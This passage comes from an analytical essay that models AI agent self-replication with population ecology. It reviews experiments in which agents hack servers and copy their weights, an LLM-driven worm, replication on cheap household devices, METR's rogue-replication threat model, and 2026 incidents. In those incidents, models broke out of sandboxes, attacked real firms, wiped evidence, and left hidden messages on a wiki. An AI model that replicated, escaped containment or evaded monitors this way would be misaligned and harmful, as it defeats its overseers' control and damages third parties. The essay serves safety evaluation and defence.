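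The third copy has the same weights as the first, and so the same abilities, which means this decline does not reflect a loss of ability. The targets differed, and each agent set up its copy in its own way, which may have made some copies less reliable than others. The one-in-a-thousand figure also does not include retries, which a real agent could make after a failure.

For a more realistic test, Palisade rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave one prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Canadian machine and left it alone. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and scaffold there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Palisade then ended the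 experiment while the last copy was still working.

This demonstration is striking, but it was one successful run, so it gives no success rate. In the closest repeated test, in which each agent had to launch its successor without help from the testing software, one Qwen model produced a working copy in two of 32 runs and another in one of 16. The design also limited each copy to one successor, because each machine's settings pointed to a single next target. Even a perfect run would therefore have produced a line of descendants rather than an expanding population.

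Palisade estimates that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and contrasts this with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intruder. The difference in speed matters because staff who respond by hand may still be cleaning one machine when the agent moves to another. But the ten-day figure comes from a 2024 survey of intrusions in general, and an intruder that moves 119 gigabytes of weights and then occupies expensive graphics chips should be easier to detect. Palisade lists both as possible signs of an agent, but adds that companies working with AI routinely move and run large models, so the same activity might look normal on the machines best suited to hosting a copy.

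In some runs the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from the website that hosts them, instead of copying them from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Downloading avoids a large transfer between two infected machines, but it makes the lineage depend on a website that could block the download. An agent that could use either method would be harder to stop than one limited to a single method.

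### A worm that thinks on stolen computers

The Toronto and Cambridge researchers built a more varied test network, which included Linux computers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices with weaknesses that are common in company networks. Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread in 2017, use a fixed method of attack, so a patch that blocks the method stops the worm. The new worm uses a language model to work out a separate approach for each machine. A patch would therefore protect only machines that had no other weakness, and the number of vulnerable machines would fall more slowly.

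The worm uses the computers it infects to run the open-weight models that do its planning, or to reach more machines. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the computers' owners pay for the electricity and hardware. Unlike a scaffold-only agent, the worm does not depend on a model provider, but the owners can still remove it from their machines.

Dividing the work between machines could also create an Allee effect. Suppose one machine in 20 is powerful enough to run the model, and the worm starts from one such machine. There is a 60% chance that none of the next ten machines it infects could run the model, in which case the worm could no longer plan if the first machine's owner switched it off. A population of a thousand would have about 50 machines that could run the model, so losing one would have little effect. Defenders who caught such a worm early would gain most by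 looking for the powerful machines.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculates in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that a full attack succeeded roughly 37% of the time. He considers that rate high enough to be worrying and low enough for the set-up to be a useful test of future models. The researchers argue that the worm is resilient even though individual attempts are fragile. Repeated attempts can make up for this fragility. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 75% after three attempts and 99% after ten.

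Retrying helps a worm much less on a monitored network. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that gets the worm removed. At a success rate of 37%, the worm then has about a 75% chance of succeeding before the alarm, even with unlimited retries. At the 19% that the largest Qwen model achieved in Palisade's test, the chance is about 54%. The worm faces this risk again with every new machine. Tests without active defenders don't measure the risk that a failed attempt could end the lineage, because failure in them only takes up time.

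Clark expects the future internet to resemble an ecology, in which some agents live off other people's infrastructure and defenders release their own agents to hunt them. Defensive agents that copied themselves would also be an introduced population, like the insects that biologists release to control pests, and their owners would need a way to remove them.

### Small models on household devices

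Few computers on the internet have the graphics chips that Palisade's agents needed. Zhou and Freeman (2026), both at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether an agent could run on much cheaper hardware. They concluded that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. They based this on several separate experiments, which readers could easily mistake for a single experiment.

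One experiment tested whether a small model could set up inference (running a model to produce answers) on hardware it had not seen before. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. The hardware ranged from a small Jetson Nano board to a Mac and a PC with a high-end graphics card. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, identifies the 9-billion-parameter model as a Qwen model and says it installed a different model, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters.

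This result is the closest the three experiments come to testing environmental match. Ordinary malware runs only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for, while an agent that can read error messages and try something else can run on more kinds. But the result doesn't show what share of real devices an agent could use, because the one hardware type that failed might be rare or might account for half the devices in people's homes.

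Another experiment tested whether a useful model could run on TV boxes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the boxes cost about 55 dollars each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for one box to run the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The researchers split the model across 15 boxes on one local network, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the boxes wrote roughly one word every three and a half seconds.

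No agent spread in this experiment. People divided the model and installed the pieces, according to 华尔街见闻. The result shows that the hardware can run a model of that size, but not that a model could assemble such a group from boxes it had infected. Few homes contain 15 TV boxes, so a group of infected boxes would have to connect across households over the internet, which would slow every message between the pieces.

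A group like this would also have a strong Allee effect, because one infected box, or even ten, could not run the model. A group with no spares fails whenever any member does. If each box is switched on 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 21% of the time. If each box stays infected for a year on average, the first of the 15 drops out after about 24 days. Spare boxes holding duplicate pieces would solve the problems of downtime and lost infections, but each working copy would then need more than 15 devices.

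The Chinese article gives a calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total, although the article gives 80,000. But a task whose steps must be done in order would go no faster with 133,000 copies than with one.

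### Eight emulated devices and a model somewhere else

Agents spread between machines in Anthropic's third experiment. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

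Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Improving at each step can greatly increase how often such models complete the whole task. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 80% of the time completes all eight in 17% of runs, while one that gets each right 95% of the time does so in 66%. A forecaster who looked only at complete runs would see little progress for a long time and then a great deal.

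The announcement drew sharp criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. He objected that Anthropic's testing software launched the agents, the agents were explicitly told to spread, and the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

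Zhou and Freeman had already described their result as an upper bound on real-world success, because the emulated devices had an open connection that needed no login. The objection about access is correct, but the experiment is still useful. Large numbers of household devices are poorly protected, as the infected TV boxes show, and the experiment measures what can happen once somebody has found a way into such a device. It cannot be used to estimate the share of devices that somebody has found a way into.

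A criminal who releases a worm will tell it to spread, so the instructions to spread in these experiments are realistic for that threat. An agent that escapes its owner's control without such instructions would need its own reason to spread, and none of the experiments tested for one. Palisade, which also separates these two threats, notes that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication even while scores on its tests were rising. Palisade also cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training the rate was 0.5%, so whether the model tried depended almost entirely on the situation.

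The most serious problem is that the worm did not copy the model that controlled it. GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server, while the worm installed an 8-billion-parameter model on the devices. Switching off the server would have stopped all further spread, although the small models would have remained. In this respect the worm, with its single point of failure, resembled a scaffold-only replicator more than the decentralised population that Zhou and Freeman warn about.

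Neither this objection nor the one about logins applies to every experiment. Palisade's agents had to break in, and its Qwen agents ran on the machines they had taken over. The Toronto worm also ran its models on infected computers. But nobody has yet shown that a small model can break into TV boxes, run on them and spread, and combining results from different experiments doesn't show it either. The agents that broke in had powerful graphics chips, the agent that spread between emulated TV boxes used a large model on a server, and the model that ran on real TV boxes didn't spread.

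### What later copies can inherit

In the founder model, a copy is no better or worse at reproducing than its parent, but Anthropic's findings suggest this could be wrong. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

The improvement came from text notes, which a copy can read as soon as it starts, and not from any change to the weights. An animal population usually adapts to a new place through selection over many generations, while an agent that has solved a problem with a particular device can pass on the solution at once. The notes are small, so they add almost nothing to the data each copy has to transfer. A later copy that switched to a newer model could keep them.

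The size of the gain could determine whether a population establishes. Suppose each copy has two chances in its lifetime to set up a successor. At a 45% success rate it makes 0.9 successors on average, so its line will eventually die out, while at 84% it makes nearly 1.7. A population might start below one successor per copy and rise above it if a few early copies lived long enough to learn. Repeated releases would then help more than the founder model predicts, if later releases could start with notes from earlier ones.

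The 84% figure may overstate the effect, because it is the highest rate among the later generations, and one generation would do best by luck even if the notes had stopped helping. Notes should be most useful when the next device resembles the last one. A solution for one brand of TV box may be useless on an oven, and a wrong explanation can mislead every copy that inherits it. The experiment shows that agents can adapt through notes on the set-up task. It did not test how much this would help them stay hidden or survive an attempt at removal.

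### Doubling every few days

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on small models to have a doubling time of days. The TV boxes are slow enough to make this plausible. To set up a successor, an agent has to write commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. If that took 100,000 tokens of output, a number chosen only for illustration, a group of boxes producing 0.39 tokens a second would need about three days. A more efficient agent would need fewer tokens.

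A population growing this slowly could still become large. Growing from one device to two million, about the size of Kimwolf, takes 21 doublings. That would take six weeks if the population doubled every two days, or about four months if it doubled every six days. Code Red's infections doubled roughly every half hour at first, and at that rate 21 doublings would take less than half a day. Defenders would therefore have far more time than they had in 2001, if they noticed the population while it was small.

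All these figures depend on suitable devices remaining plentiful and hardly any copies disappearing. The doubling time reflects both how fast copies are made and how fast they are lost. If copying alone would double the population every three days, losing each copy after an average of 4.3 days would cancel the growth. The test network could not have exposed such a problem because it had room for only three doublings, from one machine to eight, and nobody was removing copies.

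Zhou and Freeman also forecast that small models, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer, will match GLM-5.2 at these tasks by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and assume that small models keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights might be possible soon afterwards.

The forecast has a deadline of 31 December 2026, and anyone with a similar set-up can easily check whether a small model completes the cycle. A success would address part of Kurtzer's criticism, since a model that size could at least run on a group of cheap devices instead of a separate server. But the test would still involve only machines without logins. A model that passes at data-centre speed might also fail at 0.39 tokens a second, if connections time out or owners switch boxes off before it has finished.

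### How long a copy would last

A population forecast could use several of these measurements. Palisade's success rates and its time of 30 to 60 minutes per copy provide estimates for parts of the birth rate on one kind of server. Anthropic's hardware test gives a first indication of which machines could run a copy, and its notes experiment suggests how much the birth rate might rise with experience. To estimate the birth rate, a forecaster would still need to know how many suitable machines a copy would find in a day and whether one copy could infect several of them.

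The experiments provide no data on how quickly copies are lost. A short test cannot provide a loss rate just from the copies that happen to fail during it. Palisade's chain across four countries ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes. Even if copies lasted only ten days on average, any one copy would have had about a 1% chance of failing in that time. No copy failed, which is what we would expect whether copies typically last ten days or ten years.

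The likely causes of loss also differ between the habitats. Someone who rents a server pays by the hour for its graphics chips, so they have a reason to check what is using them. The owner of a TV box may never look, and the greater danger there is a power cut, a restart, a lost connection or a rival program. Zhou and Freeman argue that their kind of replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. That seems right about deliberate removal, but the copies might still not last, because a group of 15 neglected boxes can fail without anyone trying to stop it.

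The range of possible lifetimes for a copy is wide enough to outweigh the differences between models. Opus 4.6 succeeded about four times as often as the largest Qwen model, but a copy that lasts a year has 36 times as long to reproduce as one that lasts ten days.

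## METR's argument that rogue agents could persist, and the doubts about it

Nobody has measured how long a copy of an AI agent would last outside a test network, so any estimate has to rest on what computers cost and what the agent could earn before somebody shut it down. METR reasoned this way in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) and found no decisive barrier to stop rogue agents, meaning agents that no human controls, from growing to thousands or millions of human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the AI labour needed to do one person's work. METR still gave the threat a lower priority than others.

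### From one loose model to a large population

METR's argument begins with a model getting outside its developer's control. A thief or an insider could take the weights, or the model could copy them out itself. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can start an agent and leave it running.

The agent then needs money or computers. METR's main example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and persuade a company to send them money. METR estimated that agents capturing 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend that on computing power for more copies, which would earn more money. METR expected authorities to struggle to shut the agents down if they were spread across many small, hidden groups of computers. A population that kept growing could eventually do far more harm than a single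 agent.

The founder model can be rewritten in terms of money. Suppose an agent earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run, survives for L days and needs s dollars to set up a successor. If it spends all its profit on successors, its reproduction number is:

R = (e − c) × L / s

The smallest Qwen model in Palisade's experiment ran on a chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. At $1.50 an hour, c is $36 a day. If the agent earns $40 a day, lasts 50 days and needs $100 to set up a successor, it leaves two successors (R = 2). A 10% fall in earnings reduces R to zero, because the agent then only covers its rent. If earnings stay at $40 but somebody shuts each agent down after 20 days, R falls to 0.8 and the population dies out. Apart from the rent, these numbers are invented, but any business with a thin profit margin is this sensitive. The doubts about METR's argument are mostly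 reasons to expect a lower e or a shorter L.

### What the agents could afford

If "hundreds of millions" means 200 million dollars a year, that would rent about 15,000 of those chips around the clock. Thousands of human-equivalents would then be affordable if each chip ran one agent that worked as well as a person. This part of the argument looks better now than it did in 2024, because METR wrote before anyone had shown that a model small enough for one chip could break into a server and install itself there. A million human-equivalents would need either about 13 billion dollars a year or nearly 70 agents on each chip, and agents that share a chip work more slowly.

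The 15,000 chips are also an upper limit, because once the agents have taken their share of the fraud income, more copies would increase the rent but not the income. Biologists call such a limit the carrying capacity, the largest population a place can support.

It is less clear whether agents could reach that income. The models in RepliBench were good at obtaining money from simulated people and services, but one small piece of evidence from the real internet suggests otherwise. During a test in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model got online by mistake and needed a phone number to register an email address. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model tried several ways of obtaining money for the number and failed at all of them, then found a free email provider. This was a single run, and earning money was not the model's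 task, but the sum it needed was tiny compared with the rent on a graphics chip.

A loose agent would also have to compete. Computing power goes to whoever pays most for it, and a company with customers and the newest models can usually earn more from an hour on a chip than an agent running an older model can. Thousands of better-funded organisations also have the same tools, which makes it hard to earn a steady income from AI. METR partly answers this objection by using fraud as its example, because legitimate companies do not compete for the proceeds. But other criminals do, and they can use the same models and also have people who can open bank accounts. To capture 5% of the market, agents would have to take business from these criminals or find new victims, and companies that lost more money would presumably check payments more carefully.

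Rogue agents would have one advantage over the gangs because they could put all their earnings into new copies, while a gang's owners take out much of the profit to spend. Agents could also avoid rent by taking over other people's computers, as the agents in Palisade's and the Toronto researchers' experiments did. That would remove the cost c but would probably shorten L, because the owner of a hijacked server has a reason to remove the agent, whereas a hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

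### Whether anyone would notice

Large models are hard to move or run without being noticed. METR suggests that agents could avoid detection by spreading out over many hidden groups of computers, but this works best for small models, which need less hardware in each place. Copies can also avoid a large transfer from the original machine by downloading the weights from elsewhere, as some of Palisade's agents did.

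Victims have varied widely in how quickly they notice an intruder. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own monitoring, which used a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, found the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Defenders also benefit from better models, which is another change since METR wrote.

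In July 2026, Anthropic identified three organisations that Claude models had broken into that year. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. By contrast, PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded it.

The Hugging Face agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, which must have made them easier to spot. A copy trying to persist would have good reason to be less conspicuous, but it would need to stay hidden for months, and most of these intruders were active for a day or so. The incidents therefore suggest that many organisations would miss an agent's arrival, but they provide little evidence of how long it could then stay.

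### Why METR gave the threat lower priority

METR found no decisive barrier to this chain of events, but did not make it a priority, though it considered some of the abilities involved worth testing. These positions are compatible because a population of rogue agents could grow large without adding much to the total danger. Any model that can run a criminal business unaided is also useful to criminals and hostile governments, who could do similar harm with it. They would not have to wait for a population to build up, and they could use models that still need some help from people.

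An agent running inside an AI company would not have to earn money, since the company already pays for the computers. METR examined in 2026 whether agents could start "rogue deployments", running inside a company without its permission. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, the researchers did not think any of the models they assessed could hide such activity on a large scale, but warned that this could change without stronger security and monitoring.

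80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a simple reason why agents might grab extra computing power. Training rewards models for trying very aggressively to solve problems, or at least to convince people that they have, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent that wanted more computers to help with a task would have no further use for them once the task was over.

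AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that a lack of capability may prevent replication in the wild more than a lack of motivation does. It says that models recognise independence from human oversight as useful for a wide range of goals. But a model can recognise that something would be useful without trying to do it, and the incidents of 2026 involved very capable models that showed no sign of trying to establish a population.

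### Replicators that copy only their identity files

A scaffold-only replicator avoids the expense of hosting a model. The 2026 Alignment Forum post on personality self-replicators argues that the replicator could copy only its identity files, which hold its instructions, memories and character, and rent a cheap server for each copy.

This makes a dangerous replicator possible earlier, because the agent can be as capable as the best model on sale without stealing anything. But while open-weight models are too weak to run such an agent for long, its copies depend on a few companies, each of which can cut off any copies it recognises.

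The copies may be difficult to recognise. A provider sees the requests but not the files on the agent's server, so it has to look for signs such as an account that runs day and night with no human taking part. Hosting companies can look for new servers, throwaway email addresses and files copied from one machine to the next. But plenty of legitimate software behaves the same way, and so do bots that write fake product reviews.

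A second provider would help the agents only if it failed to recognise them. Suppose a copy can switch between five providers, and each has an 80% chance of identifying and blocking it. If the providers detect it independently, all five will block it 33% of the time, so the copy usually keeps access to at least one. If they share what they know, that figure could be close to 80%. Sharing information would be much less useful if the agents had a good enough open-weight model.

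People who have discussed the idea expect these agents to be r-selected, an ecological term for species such as mice and dandelions that produce many offspring, invest little in each, and lose most of them. On this view, as soon as there was a niche, meaning a way for a self-replicating agent to earn enough to cover its costs, copies would multiply until the niche could support no more. They would soon fill the neighbouring niches as well, since an agent could identify changes that would help it operate somewhere new and start a copy with those changes.

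The comparison is only partly right. A dandelion seed takes the parent little energy to make, and it then feeds itself or dies. An agent's identity files also cost almost nothing to copy, but every copy must pay to run its model from the first day, and a leading model can be expensive to run. In the formula above, cheap copying lowers s but doesn't change c. If each copy earns less than it costs to run, R is zero however cheap the copying is. Once a profitable niche existed, the speed of breeding would determine how long defenders had to respond. Similarly, among introduced birds, fast breeding was a better guide to how far a species spread than to whether it established.

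The post describes two ways these agents could improve. They can rewrite their own files deliberately, and those whose files happen to work better will leave more copies. Few other replicators can improve in both ways. But most changes to a working system make it worse, and many biological lineages have died out despite natural selection. A population that shrinks from the start also doesn't have enough time for selection to work.

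Today's commercial models also show little initiative, which makes them poor candidates for self-replication. One person who runs an OpenClaw agent for research found that it seldom did anything without asking permission. They expected the danger to rise when open-weight models caught up, because their owners can train the caution out of them. Guesses about timing varied widely in early 2026. One participant in the discussion put the chance of seeing self-replicating agents by the end of the year at 50%, while another put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 at below 20%. These estimates are compatible, since an agent that earns barely enough to cover its costs might do little damage.

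### How often agents get out

The first step of METR's argument is no longer entirely hypothetical. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The agents were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that this was not really a case of running amok.

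The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. In each, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a simulated company. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In the most damaging incident, the invented company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In the second incident, Mythos 5 uploaded the package to PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further inside. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's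 application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026. The first search had missed this incident because it left out some runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, and no others as severe.

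These counts give very different rates depending on what goes on the bottom of the fraction:

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first three incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| The six runs in those incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| All four incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The last figure is so low mainly because Claude never had an opportunity in most of those transcripts. Even the first figure is rough. Three in 141,006 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000 if the incidents were independent, but they were not, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

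The rate of one in 47,000 is also a poor measure of how likely an agent is to get out when it can, because an incident requires both an open connection and a model that uses it. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those percentages may not carry over to the real internet, but they suggest that incidents were rare mostly because the test environments were nearly always sealed. A company with careless partners could have a far higher rate using the same models.

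Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. After further analysis, it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the models continue their tasks, and that the models had been reckless. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

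### Later incidents

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes later AISI tests in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations, including by trying to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. According to Fortune (2026), the agents running on Anthropic's model also created fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done. This matters for persistence because Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment in its own four cases.

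*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had identified six further incidents of its own by September. Soon afterwards Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, which a headline quoted by Willison (2026) calls the first known breakout by Google's AI. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, a newsletter article (Coleman, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times during testing and disclosed only 27 of those occasions. These are allegations reported second-hand, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial breach of the rules to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

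Most of what is known about the incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them, and outside checks have been limited. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review would be brief and answer only specific questions. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

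### Breaking out is not the same as escaping

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types that news reports tend to conflate. Agents have already broken into systems they had no permission to enter and escaped from environments meant to contain them. Full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside were both still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026.

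An agent that breaks out can act on distant computers while its model keeps running where it always did. It can do real damage there, but it stops when someone shuts the model down. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents each worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours and never copied their weights to another machine, so no copy could carry on when a run ended. In the founder model, these agents had a birth rate of zero. In a full escape, the agent would keep running on computers that its developer does not control, but it would have to pay for them or stay hidden.

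The incidents were therefore not introductions of a self-sustaining population, although they did show that agents can get past the captivity barrier. They are also weak evidence about what would happen after a full escape, because the agents were trying to pass tests, not to establish themselves in the wild. If there really were 80 breakouts and none founded a lasting population, the chance of establishment per breakout would probably be below 4%, but that inference holds only if the agents were trying to establish themselves.

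A few traces outlasted the runs that produced them. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then had an AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used, and within hours was sharing sites that Reuters had not mentioned. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Since outsiders found these sites so quickly, there may be others that nobody has found, and the public count of incidents is probably too low.

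Messages like these could support a replicator that METR's argument does not cover. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that agents in separate sealed environments left each other instructions in a shared store of software, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if such messages travelled between people's personal agents by email or shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm. The worm would consist only of text, and it would need no income because the owners of the agents it reached would already be paying for the servers and the model. It would last only as long as agents kept obeying instructions from strangers, which developers are trying to prevent. No text is yet known to have spread this way between different people's agents.

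## What replication evaluations should measure

Whether an agent's copies would last depends on how fast each copy makes working successors and how fast copies stop running. Current tests measure part of the first rate and almost nothing of the second. The cases from biology and computer security suggest what else to measure, because researchers in those fields could compare introductions that lasted with ones that died out.

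### Nine measurements

The table pairs each biological predictor with its counterpart for AI agents. The third column separates traits of the agent from features of its environment, which includes the people who release agents. A result about the agent alone should hold in any environment, but testers have to measure each environment an agent might reach, and measure it again when security or prices change.

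| Biological predictor | Counterpart for AI agents | Depends on | How to measure it safely | Do current tests measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and independence of releases | Copies that start out, separate launches, and how many copies share a provider or a weakness | Environment | Count launches and containment failures; cut off one provider in a closed network and count the survivors | No |
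| Environmental match | Fit with the available hardware, security and income | Both | Imitate the settings of randomly chosen real networks; offer simulated paid work | Partly: simulated income, some hardware, weak security |
| Minimum viable group (Allee effect) | Fewest copies or devices that keep going when some fail | Both | Start groups of different sizes and switch members off at random | No |
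| Birth rate | Working successors per copy per day, including time spent searching | Both | Make most machines in the network unusable and let agents search | Partly: success per attempt and time per copy |
| Death rate | Share of copies that stop each day, by cause | Mainly environment | Leave copies running for weeks among restarts, bills and administrators | No |
| Breadth of habitat | Share of real machines that could host a copy | Both | Test many machine types and weight each by how common it is | Partly: nine hardware types, unweighted |
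| Adaptation between generations | Change in success from the first copies to later ones | Mainly agent | Give later copies unfamiliar devices, with and without inherited notes | Partly: notes on one set-up task |
| Detectability | Share of copies that defenders find, and how soon | Both | Hide a known number of copies in normal traffic and ask defenders to find them | Barely: SOCK's stealth score |
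| Ease of removal | Organisations that must act, and share of cleaned machines that copies re-enter | Mainly environment | Run clean-up drills in a closed network | No |

Invasion history was one of the three predictors that held up across animals and plants, but the table omits it because laboratory tests cannot provide it.

Most of the quantities in the table depend on both the agent and its environment, so testers would have to run several agents in each of several networks. Suppose agent A has a reproduction number of 3 in a carelessly run network and 0.2 in a well-run one, while agent B has 1.5 and 1.2. A has the higher average, but only B could establish in both. Anyone defending a well-run network who ranked the agents by a single average score would wrongly treat A as the greater threat.

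The copying rate also depends on what testers count as a copy. Palisade counted one when the newly installed model answered a request, and did not require it to do anything else. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a definition better suited to forecasting. It counts an active system only if the system can help add further systems, and it treats a controller and its helpers as one unit if they act together. Copied weights that nobody runs do not count.

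For environmental match, the existing tests all use conditions from the easy end of the range. Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Palisade gave each target a single planted weakness and no defences. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) used a network in which every machine had at least one weakness. These choices make sense in a first demonstration, but they don't show whether agents could replicate in harder conditions.

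Evaluators can measure detectability by planting copies and counting how many defenders find, as Californian organisers did when they tested their divers with plastic seaweed. If defenders find 60 of 100 planted copies, they are probably finding about 60% of all copies. If they also find 30 copies that the agents have made since, there are probably about 50 of those in total. The estimate of 50 is too low if the agents' own copies are better hidden than the planted ones.

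Evaluations should score finding an intruder and removing it separately, because they are different skills. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI defenders against an AI attacker in a simulated company network. A small model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not replace the stolen login details, and it locked itself out of machines it was meant to protect. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it took with no defender.

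### How many targets a copy must try

Suppose each attempt on a suitable machine succeeds with probability p, and a copy makes n attempts before it stops running. The copy then leaves n × p successors on average, so the reproduction number exceeds one only if n is greater than 1/p.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and the smallest Qwen model 33%. To produce more than one new copy on average, a copy would have to try more than about 1.2 suitable targets at the Opus rate and more than 3 at the Qwen rate. The Opus figure is too favourable for a real lineage, because Opus installed the largest Qwen model instead of itself. That model's success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% at the three successive targets correspond to about 5, 11 and 16 attempts.

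At those numbers, each copy produces only one new copy on average. In the founder model, a single copy needs a reproduction number of two for a 50% chance of establishing, which doubles the requirement to about 2.5 targets at an 81% success rate and 6 at 33%.

The number of attempts depends on how long a copy lasts and how often it finds a suitable machine. Dividing the average time between suitable targets by p gives the shortest average lifetime at which the population could sustain itself:

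| Success per attempt | One suitable target an hour | One a day | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.2 hours | 1.2 days | 1.2 months |
| 33% | 3 hours | 3 days | 3 months |
| 19% | 5.3 hours | 5.3 days | 5.3 months |

The required lifetime changes about fourfold down a column and about 700-fold across a row. Palisade's experiment measured only the smaller effect, because its prompt named the target and the agent didn't have to search for one. To measure the search as well, testers could hide a few dozen suitable machines among a thousand that are patched, too weak or switched off, and record how many suitable ones each copy finds in a week.

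If failed attempts raise alarms, agents that often fail to copy themselves also survive for less time, which widens the gap between good and bad copiers.

### How fast defenders must clear copies

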